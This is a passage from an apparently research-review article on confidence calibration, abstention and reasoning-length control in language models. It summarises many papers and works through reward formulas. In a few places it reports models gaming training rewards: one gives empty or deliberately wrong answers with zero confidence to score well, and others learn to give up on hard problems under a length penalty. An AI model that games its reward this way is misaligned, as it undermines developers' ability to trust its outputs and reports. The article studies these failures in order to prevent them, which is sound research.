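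The prompt's wording also affected how often Gemma abstained. With the original prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100, so Gemma's results reflect a favourable prompt.

The ratings in words were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for the rescaled probabilities. Even so, adding them to the probabilities improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. A model may act on a poor signal, so evidence that its confidence affects its behaviour does not show that the confidence is accurate.

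The experiment tested only multiple-choice trivia, on non-reasoning models that mostly replied with a single number. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the results hold when a model reasons at length. They also dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which left too little variation to analyse. But a model that almost never abstains may be a case of monitoring without control. If so, leaving it out makes control look more common than it is.

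### Confidence and the length of reasoning

Cao and colleagues tested a different use of confidence, deciding how long to reason. They ranked each model's 100 problems by its feeling of knowing, and again by its judgment of learning, and each time compared the 30 lowest-confidence problems with the 30 highest. Accuracy was generally higher on the high-confidence problems, especially when they were ranked by judgment of learning, which the model gave later. Reasoning length had no consistent relation to confidence across models, as Anthropic's models often wrote less when confidence was high, while several open-weight models wrote more.

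The two sortings are not equally informative, because only the feeling of knowing comes early enough to guide effort. The judgment of learning comes after the model has finished reasoning, and long, difficult reasoning may itself have lowered the score. However, the feeling of knowing was often the weaker predictor of accuracy. In Gemma 4, for example, its AUROC was 0.534, close to chance, so it gave the model little to act on.

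Anthropic's models produce shorter traces on high-confidence problems, possibly because high confidence leads them to stop sooner, or possibly because easy problems have shorter solutions. In this set-up, the model's early confidence score is in its context before it starts solving. Changing that score while keeping the problem the same would show whether the score itself affects trace length.

### Why a model might abstain well but allocate effort badly

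The two results are compatible because confidence is easier to connect to abstaining than to reasoning length. In the abstention experiment, the prompt gave the model the option to abstain, and the model made one choice that required only an estimate of whether its answer was right. Reasoning length depends on many decisions to continue or stop, often without instructions about when to do either. Making those decisions well also requires predicting what more work would achieve, and confidence doesn't provide that prediction. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues fits this explanation, since their models also faced a single decision with stated payoffs and acted sensibly on their own estimates.

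Comparing average lengths can also hide good control, because some low-confidence problems are not worth much effort. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on each of six hopeless problems and 6,000 on each of four that are hard but solvable. Its average on these ten low-confidence problems is 3,000 tokens. If ten easy problems each take 3,000 tokens to write out, the two averages are equal, even though the model has allocated its effort sensibly.

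A better test would measure how much further reasoning helps. Researchers would run the model several times on each problem with a small token budget and several times with a large one, and record how much accuracy improves. They would then let the model choose its own length. A model that controls its effort well should reason longer on the problems where the larger budget helped, even among problems on which it was equally confident. Cao and colleagues did not run this test, so their result shows that low confidence doesn't reliably lead to longer reasoning, but not how much this hurts the models' performance. The gains from their scaffold, which a later section covers, are better evidence that the models were failing to retry when it would have helped.

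Liu and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that models have limited ability to estimate how much further effort would help or to decide when to persist and when to move on, but they note that little research has been done on this.

### Questions that should not get an answer

Every question in the abstention experiment had a correct option, so the model's own uncertainty was the only reason to abstain. Real users also ask questions that nobody should answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were little better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and it did so even in mathematics and science, which much of that training covered.

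Those figures describe models from mid-2025 and earlier, several generations ago. The abstention results from Bhattacharyya and colleagues cover later models but different tasks, so they don't show whether the problem Kirichenko and colleagues found persists. The 24% is best read as a warning that training for correct answers can damage abstention. This would be unsurprising, because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else never makes abstaining better than guessing.

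A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't detect a problem such as a false premise, which is poor monitoring, or because it detects the problem and answers anyway, which is poor control. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) attributes the failure to poor control, since reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution but still didn't abstain. If that is right, training a model to detect unsolvable problems would help less than training it to act on what it already detects. A developer can tell which failure a model has by training a classifier on its activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then checking whether the model abstains on the questions the classifier marks as unanswerable.

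### What people and models write while solving problems

Much of the evidence about control in reasoning models comes from reading their traces. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared traces from 18 models with transcripts of people thinking aloud. They drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from the cognitive science literature, including self-awareness (assessing one's own knowledge and whether the task is solvable), evaluation (judging whether the overall approach is working), verification (checking a particular step) and backtracking. They used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element appeared in about 192,000 model traces and 1,346 human transcripts. The direct comparison between people and models used only 30 problems, which people solved aloud, with one trace per problem from each of 15 models.

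Every element in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more frequent there after adjusting for length. Self-awareness was one of the few that people showed more often.

The larger difference between people and models was in when the elements appeared. People talked about their goals and their own limits somewhat more on open-ended case analyses than on story problems with definite answers, while models did so less. Models also verified and evaluated much less on the open-ended problems, while people did so at similar rates on both kinds of problem. Li and colleagues suggest that models check their work mainly where an answer can be recomputed, which is consistent with training on problems that a program can grade.

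People's mistakes were also easier to spot than models'. The logical coherence of human transcripts, scored from 0 to 2, fell from 1.81 when the answer was right to 1.02 when it was wrong. In models it fell by only 0.18. People also spent more of their reasoning on managing themselves when they were wrong (25%) than when they were right (17%), sometimes remarking that they were bad at this type of problem. Models showed no significant difference. A supervisor who reads a model's trace for signs of confusion will therefore miss many of its failures.

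Verification took up a 71% smaller share of the models' reasoning in wrong traces than in right ones, and evaluation a 44% smaller share. The type of problem could explain part of this gap, because the models checked less on open-ended problems and may also have gotten more of them wrong. The gap doesn't by itself show that more checking would have prevented the mistakes.

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the models' reasoning by prescribing its structure. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of elements most associated with success and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions. They placed these instructions before the problem. For a dilemma, the instructions tell the model to identify the competing positions, then think of possible resolutions, then work out where each one leads. They tested 15 open-weight models on 50 problems of each of 11 types, and grouped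 the models by their accuracy without the instructions.

| Five models in each group | Change in accuracy, all problem types | Change on open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 |

Results varied widely around these averages by model and type of problem. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a very small model, lost 13.1 points overall. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B gained 21.3 points on open-ended problems but lost 22.7 on well-structured ones. Such a prompt can easily lower scores, so it is worth testing on the model and type of task it will be used for.

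The largest gain, 18.8 points for the strongest models on dilemmas, is also the hardest to interpret. Dilemmas have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. Some of the improvement may only mean that the responses became more like Sonnet's. The strongest models' gain of 5.9 points on well-structured problems is smaller but more trustworthy.

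The prompt fixed the order of steps in advance for each type of problem, regardless of how a particular attempt was going. The gains suggest that strong models can carry out useful steps they would otherwise skip, but this doesn't show that a model notices when it needs them.

### Whether a written check changes anything

A model can monitor itself without writing anything about it. In the abstention experiment, Gemma wrote no reasoning, yet a linear formula applied to its activations just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in its rescaled probabilities and 39% of the variation in its ratings. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that people thinking aloud tend not to mention well-practised steps. A reasoning trace that contains no checks is therefore weak evidence that the model did not monitor itself.

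The presence of checks is also weak evidence, because a model can write "let me double-check" and then repeat the same mistake. Liu and colleagues list several failures of this kind, including reflection that reinforces an error and final answers that contradict the reasoning before them. On the algorithmic problems that Li and colleagues studied, backtracking and self-awareness were both associated with failure. They may not have caused it, since a model that has made mistakes has more to go back over, but the association makes counting such passages a poor way to measure control.

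A more direct method is to stop the trace just before a check, have the model answer, then let it continue through the check and answer again. Suppose a developer does this with 1,000 traces, and 300 of the first answers are wrong. After the check, 30 of the wrong answers have become right and 10 of the right ones have become wrong, so accuracy has risen from 70% to 72%. The checks left nearly all the right answers unchanged, as they should, but corrected only 10% of the wrong ones. The developer can compare that benefit with the number of extra tokens the checks used.

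Another method is to change a number in the step before the check, let the model continue, and see whether it finds the error. If it writes that everything is consistent, the check is not working. The test also needs unaltered traces, because a model that always reports an error would otherwise get a perfect score.

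## Training a model to state its confidence accurately

If a model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with a 3% chance of being right scores 0.03 on average. Training therefore favours answering every question, however unsure the model is.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. A model would make mistakes even if it had learned from entirely true text, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach it to admit what it doesn't know, but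 developers compete on benchmarks that give no credit for doing so. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so a model that said "I don't know" would score lower on them than an otherwise identical model that guessed.

The argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much of today's overconfidence the grading causes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists other causes, including training on human ratings, which can lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. Developers may also have commercial reasons to prefer confident answers, which a later section covers.

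Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer would still earn 1 and "I don't know" 0. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*:

*Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

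Some earlier tests also penalised errors, but most didn't tell the model how large the penalty was, so a cautious model would do well when the penalty was heavy and badly when it was light. If the prompt states the threshold, the same model can do best at every setting, and a tester can check whether its error rate falls as the threshold rises. Models would probably need training to do this well, since none of the four in Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiment followed a stated threshold exactly.

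The same idea can serve as a training reward, but a single threshold teaches a model only whether an answer falls above or below it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 0.5. When they asked the model for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, not much better than 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Rewarding abstention can also stop a model from attempting hard questions, so it never learns to solve them.

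### A reward for the number itself

The main method of Damani and colleagues asks for a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer. It then subtracts that answer's Brier score, the squared gap between *q* and the outcome *z* (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

*Reward = z − (q − z)²*

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9, but only −0.01 at 0.1.

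To see which confidence pays best, let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right, and average over the two outcomes:

*Expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²)*

*= 2pq − q²*

*= p² − (q − p)²*

The term (*q* − *p*)² lowers the expected reward unless *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which gives an expected reward of *p*². For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.64 with a stated confidence of 0.8, and 0.60 with a stated confidence of 1. Because *p*² rises with *p*, a model can't gain by swapping its best answer for a worse one whose failure is easier to predict.

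The reward needs the 1 point for being right. With the squared gap alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model that way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Another common penalty, the logarithmic score, has the same weakness even when a right answer earns its point. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options, training with the logarithmic score again reduced accuracy to zero, while training with the squared gap gave 34.4%. On real questions, accuracy didn't collapse with the logarithmic score, but it was 2.6 points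 lower than with the squared gap.

As a side effect, the squared-gap reward puts less weight on progress with very hard questions than the plain right-or-wrong reward does. If the model's stated confidence equals its chance of success, raising that chance from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. The right-or-wrong reward adds 0.1 in both cases. Developers training a model on very hard questions should watch for this effect.

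### What the squared-gap reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the plain reward, both alone and paired with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its answers.

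| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Plain reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Squared-gap reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error, so calibration improved with little or no loss of accuracy. In one example, both trained models gave the wrong name when asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, but the plain model gave a confidence of 100% and the better-calibrated one gave 25%.

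After training on mathematics, the squared-gap reward gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems and the plain reward gave 0.26, with nearly equal accuracy. The second model had the same ECE as the squared-gap model but was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues matched that 0.78 by first fine-tuning the squared-gap model on 500 solutions to which another model had added specific doubts. This fine-tuning lowered accuracy outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

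The trained model also writes a short analysis of possible errors before it states its confidence. Omitting the analysis raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the average output from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained without the confidence reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward, and a developer who pays by the token can keep much of it without the analysis.

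On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with the squared-gap reward, compared with 0.38 with the plain reward. The improvement was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Confidence that stays stuck

The derivation shows which stated confidence earns the most reward, but reinforcement learning learns only from values the model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before training, three open models gave a confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of their attempts, even though many of their answers were wrong.

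This slows learning a great deal. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives a confidence of 0.95 on 99 of 100 attempts and 0.3 on the other. By the formula Wang and colleagues derive, the training push toward 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if the model gave each value half the time.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the larger Qwen3-14B remained overconfident throughout 437 steps of reinforcement learning. Its average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. Training it instead to state the confidence that a classifier estimated from its activations reduced its ECE to 0.031. According to the paper, the reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't rule out that the reward could work on this model.

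Wang and colleagues train the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 attempts at each question and give each attempt a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that attempt's own result. If 60% of the attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

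On Qwen3-8B, starting from this warm-up lowered the squared-gap method's average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. AUROC and accuracy rose slightly. The warm-up improved calibration and discrimination for all five training methods compared. Without reinforcement learning afterwards, however, the warm-up made discrimination on general questions worse than in the original model.

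The paper is less clear on whether the squared-gap reward improves discrimination without the warm-up. AUROC did not rise during training, but on the final mathematics tests it was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

Other successors change what the confidence should match, or which part of the system learns it:

- *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) rewards confidence for matching the success rate over several attempts. This is less noisy than a single result, but gives right and wrong attempts at one question the same target.
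- *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a confidence stated for the reasoning as well as one for the answer.
- DCPO, a method that *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes, trains the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately, because the two goals can pull a model in different directions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues it had a slightly lower ECE than the squared-gap reward on mathematics and a slightly higher one elsewhere, so separation alone is no clear improvement.
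- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives the job to a separate companion model. It reports that the squared-gap reward put over 99% of responses on one mathematics contest at the very top or bottom of the scale.

A system that sets effort in advance needs a confidence estimate before reasoning starts, which is harder to train than one given afterward. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state one estimate before reasoning and another after. The early estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered unless training began with the reward for those estimates.

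### Matching the model's own uncertainty

The methods described so far aim for confidence that matches accuracy. Another aim is confidence that matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. If a model gives the same wrong date in nine of ten attempts, a confidence of 0.9 matches its consistency, though not its accuracy.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train for this kind of faithfulness. The model attaches a confidence to every sentence, and the reward favours numbers close to the agreement among its own samples. Other parts of the reward protect accuracy and ordinary calibration. The model also predicts what share of its confidence numbers will be close enough, and training uses that prediction to decide how strongly to reinforce the more faithful responses:

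*Weight = 2 − (predicted share − actual share)²*

If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, the weight is 1.84. A perfect prediction gives a weight of 2. The idea is that a model that learns to judge its own performance will also learn how to improve it.

Training on 2,000 trivia questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness across ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83, without reducing either model's accuracy. An earlier method that uses only prompts, *MetaFaith* (2025), raised Llama's score to 0.67 but lowered its accuracy from 31% to 28%.

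The paper's headline figure of "up to 63%" makes the extra weighting look more effective than it is. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, where ordinary reinforcement learning had left faithfulness slightly below its starting point. For Llama, ordinary training already reached a faithfulness of 0.77, so the weighting added 9%.

In a second step, another model turns the numbers into hedging phrases suited to the reader, because people may find a confidence number on every sentence awkward to read.

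Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be measured without an answer key, but it can be high even when the answers are wrong, because the model may repeat the same misconception. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on its own consistency scores, with and without first correcting them to match observed accuracy, and found that the correction reduced overconfidence. A developer with even a modest set of graded answers should probably make that correction.

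Agreement may also differ from what the model uses to state its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a linear formula predicted the stated confidence much better from the activations just after the answer than from those just before it, explaining about 75% of the variation compared with 20%. This suggests that the model assesses how well the finished answer fits the question, rather than reporting how easily it produced the answer.

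### Finding out whether the training worked

A model can improve its calibration by learning which kinds of questions it usually gets right, without assessing any particular answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) criticises earlier fine-tuning for encouraging this by assigning the same confidence to whole categories of questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of algebra problems and 40% of geometry problems right, and learns to say 0.8 for all algebra and 0.4 for all geometry. On a test with equal numbers of each, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.71, but within either subject its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

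To check whether a model's confidence reflects more than the type of question, a developer can calculate AUROC separately within each category and within groups of questions of similar length and format. A stricter test compares the model's confidence on right and wrong attempts at the same question, so that only the answers differ. If the model was fine-tuned on confidence targets, the developer can also train a second copy with the targets shuffled among questions in the same category. If that copy does just as well, the first learned nothing more specific than category averages.

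Confidence can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) includes prompts that test this by putting the same answer in the model's turn and in the user's. Because the answer is the same, any difference in confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

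Another test is to ask a model for its confidence in several competing answers, one at a time. If only one can be right, the total should not exceed 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B's total was higher, on average, for the questions it got wrong. For the model trained by Damani and colleagues, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets.

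Good calibration on the training subject often fails to carry over to new ones, and an average can hide this. Damani and colleagues report an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on six other datasets, but the ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model was right 12% of the time, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time. With accuracies that extreme, most of the error must be overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, so the model's confidence changed too little between a hard subject and an easy one. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern within mathematics, where accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

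To reveal this, a developer should hold out whole subjects, some easier than the training material and some harder, and compare average confidence with accuracy on each. The gap's direction matters as much as its size. The developer should also measure AUROC. On CommonsenseQA, an easy subject, the plainly trained model nearly always stated certainty and had an ECE of only 0.09, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

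These tests need repeating after any further training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that one measure of confidence quality could drop by up to 0.29 between one pass over the fine-tuning data and the next.

Some tasks have no answer to check. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes advice, creative writing and facts that change over time. The squared-gap reward can't handle the first two either, because computing it requires marking the answer right or wrong. Long factual answers are an intermediate case. Kalai and colleagues can count a biography with any falsehood as an error, but they acknowledge that the number of falsehoods should matter too. Splitting the biography into separate claims, each with its own confidence, makes most of it checkable.

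When a model gives advice, a developer can define success as, for example, "an experienced adviser would approve this reply", and have two people grade a sample independently without seeing the model's confidence. If they mostly agree, their grades can serve as a small answer key. Frequent disagreement means the model has no stable outcome to predict, and training on one grader's opinions would teach it that person's taste. For facts that change, the developer should date the answer key and regrade old answers before reusing them.

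## Training a model to decide how long to reason

Some models are trained to reason for longer or shorter according to an effort level set by the user, while others are trained to judge from the problem how much reasoning is worthwhile. Effort levels are now a standard feature of commercial models, but most of the detailed evidence on models that choose their own effort comes from small open models.

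### Training a model to obey an effort level

The simplest effort setting turns reasoning on or off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned this from examples, some with a full reasoning trace before the answer and some with an empty one. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that software can then switch reasoning off by inserting the empty trace itself.

Qwen3 also accepts a token budget. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software interrupts it and inserts an instruction to stop, and the model answers from its reasoning so far. Its developers never trained it to do this, and the ability emerged from the mixed training. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), performance on four mathematics, coding and science benchmarks rises smoothly with the budget. Nvidia did train Nemotron 3 Ultra to handle interruptions, by cutting reasoning traces at random lengths and pairing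 each shortened trace with the original final answer.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models take their effort level from the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The line "Reasoning effort: high" makes them reason longer than "Reasoning effort: low", but only because training has linked those words to different amounts of reasoning. According to Raschka, a developer can create this link by fine-tuning on examples that pair each level with responses of a suitable length, or by running reinforcement learning with a larger length penalty when the effort level is low. He suspects that OpenAI did both, but the company has not published the details.

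*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for three modes (no reasoning, "Think High" and "Think Max"), each with its own length penalty and limit on the amount of text. DeepSeek then combined them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities a specialist would have given. Think Max also adds an instruction to the system prompt that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." This instruction would not have the same effect on a model without this training.

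Moonshot AI gave each training problem for Kimi K3 its own token budget. According to Raschka, a response to a simple problem with a checkable answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, but any response that exceeds the budget scores −1. Since a wrong answer within the budget scores higher than a right one over it, a model near the limit does best to give whatever answer it has. Moonshot first trained a max-effort specialist with generous budgets, then lowered the budgets to train high-effort and low-effort specialists. It trained a separate set of three for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then distilled all nine specialists into one model.

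Training with tight token budgets can leave a model unable to benefit from extra tokens when it has them. While training the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot alternated between periods with and without a budget. It applied a problem's budget only once the model solved that problem often enough. In tests on a related model, this method cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

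Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes an effort value between 0 and 1 instead of a word. During reinforcement learning, the system prompt stated the value, and the reward charged more per token when the value was low. The company has not published its formula, but Raschka suggests that the reward worked roughly like this:

*Reward = score for the answer − price per token at the requested effort × number of tokens*

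An effort level of this kind sets a penalty on tokens, like the penalty on computation in the stopping rule from the first section. Suppose the penalty for 2,000 more tokens is 0.10 points at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. If those tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.40 to 0.55, the model should use them at either level. If they would raise it only from 0.90 to 0.92, the model should use them only at high effort. The user sets the penalty, but the model has to estimate the gain from further reasoning, so it still needs good monitoring.

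DeepSeek has since switched to a numeric scale too. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash prompt template, whose scale runs from 1 to 100.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the effort settings of GPT-5.6 either. Outsiders can count the tokens each level uses, but they don't know which penalties or budgets produced the levels, which tasks the training covered, or whether choosing a level does anything beyond changing the system prompt. A higher effort setting doesn't always produce longer reasoning. One 27-billion-parameter model in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reasoned for a median of 20,000 tokens at low effort, 16,000 at medium and 82,000 at extra-high.

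### How a length penalty teaches a model to give up

For a model to learn to choose its own effort, good choices have to earn more reward than bad ones. Many attempts build on group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. It compares each answer's reward with those of the model's other answers to the same problem:

*Advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation*

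Training then favours answers with a positive advantage. In the first section's example, where two of eight attempts were right, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A length penalty changes this. Suppose the eight answers have lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens, and each loses 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens. Their advantages are then:

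| Length in tokens | All eight right | Only the longest right | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.53 | +0.83 | +1.53 |
| 2,000 | +1.09 | +0.46 | +1.09 |
| 3,000 | +0.65 | +0.09 | +0.65 |
| 4,000 | +0.22 | −0.28 | +0.22 |
| 5,000 | −0.22 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| 6,000 | −0.65 | −1.01 | −0.65 |
| 7,000 | −1.09 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 8,000 | −1.53 | +1.93 | −1.53 |

When all eight answers are right, the shortest gets the highest advantage, as intended. The advantages are the same when all eight are wrong, so training favours short wrong answers. When only the longest answer is right, it gets the highest advantage, but the three shortest wrong answers also get positive ones. The 7,000-token attempt, which may have been close to a solution, gets the lowest. After enough problems like this, the model learns to give up on hard ones.

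Reducing the length penalty doesn't help when the answers are all right or all wrong. Cutting it a hundredfold, to 0.001 points per 1,000 tokens, shrinks the differences in reward and their standard deviation equally, so the advantages stay the same. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, point out that this gives tiny differences in length among right answers as much weight as the difference between right and wrong. They fix this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. To avoid rewarding wrong answers for being short, a developer can apply the length term only to right answers, as Wen and colleagues do in MetaCtrl.

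He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained three Qwen3 models with a plain length penalty and found problems that differed by model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gradually shortened its reasoning until about step 35, when the length collapsed, and its accuracy later fell. In the 4-billion-parameter model, right answers kept getting shorter but wrong ones stayed long, and more responses ended without a usable answer. The 8-billion-parameter model was more stable. Rewarding length instead was no better, because responses quickly grew toward the limit and became more repetitive, until only 35% to 40% of those from the smallest and largest models contained a final answer.

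### Length matters mainly on partly solvable questions

He and colleagues also measured on which questions the length of the reasoning affects accuracy. They had each model answer 64 times every question from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), then grouped the questions by how often the model was right. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on questions the model solved more than 75% of the time, and low at every length on questions it solved 25% of the time or less. Length made a large difference only on the questions in between, where accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the model's right answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer.

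This result is evidence against the assumption, built into many methods, that harder problems deserve more reasoning. It fits the stopping rule, which assigns no further tokens to a hopeless problem. It also means a model's confidence could help determine how long it reasons, provided the extra reasoning is reserved for problems the model has a moderate chance of solving.

The comparison has limits. The attempts at each question differed in length by chance, and some may have run long because they had already gone wrong, so stopping them earlier would not have made them correct. No attempt could exceed 16,384 tokens, so a question that seemed unsolvable might be solvable with a much longer attempt. The counts that He and colleagues give also imply only 20 to 82 partly solvable questions, or 2% to 7% of a benchmark, depending on the model.

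Their training runs also support the finding. The plain length penalty shortened reasoning at every level of difficulty, but accuracy changed mainly on the partly solvable questions, where it often improved. Shorter reasoning can help on these questions too, so a fixed rule such as "think longer when unsure" would be risky.

Their own method, CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation), works out the useful direction separately for each question. The model answers 16 times, and CARE compares the accuracy of the eight shorter answers with that of the eight longer ones:

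*Reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + d × length ÷ maximum length*

Here *d* is −1 if the shorter half was more accurate, +1 if the longer half was, and 0 if they tied. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the halves tie and length has no effect. This avoids the results shown in the first and last columns of the table above.

CARE's length term also applies to wrong answers, and it can be nearly as large as the reward for being right. With the training limit of 6,144 tokens and *d* at +1, a wrong answer of 6,000 tokens earns 0.98, while a right answer of 500 tokens earns 1.08. The direction is also noisy, because one answer can change it. When He and colleagues recalculated it from eight randomly chosen answers, it matched the full group's direction about three quarters of the time on questions where the full group showed a preference.

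Even so, CARE was more accurate and more concise than plain GRPO on average at all three model sizes. The headline saving of 37% overstates what CARE adds to plain GRPO, because it compares the trained 4-billion-parameter model with the same model before any reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO reduced tokens by 30% without rewarding brevity, probably because training cut off any response at 6,144 tokens.

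### Adjusting the reward for difficulty

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, start from the assumption that CARE rejects, that harder questions gain at least as much from extra reasoning as easier ones. Their method, CODA, measures difficulty by the share of 16 answers that are right. Wrong answers earn nothing, and right ones earn:

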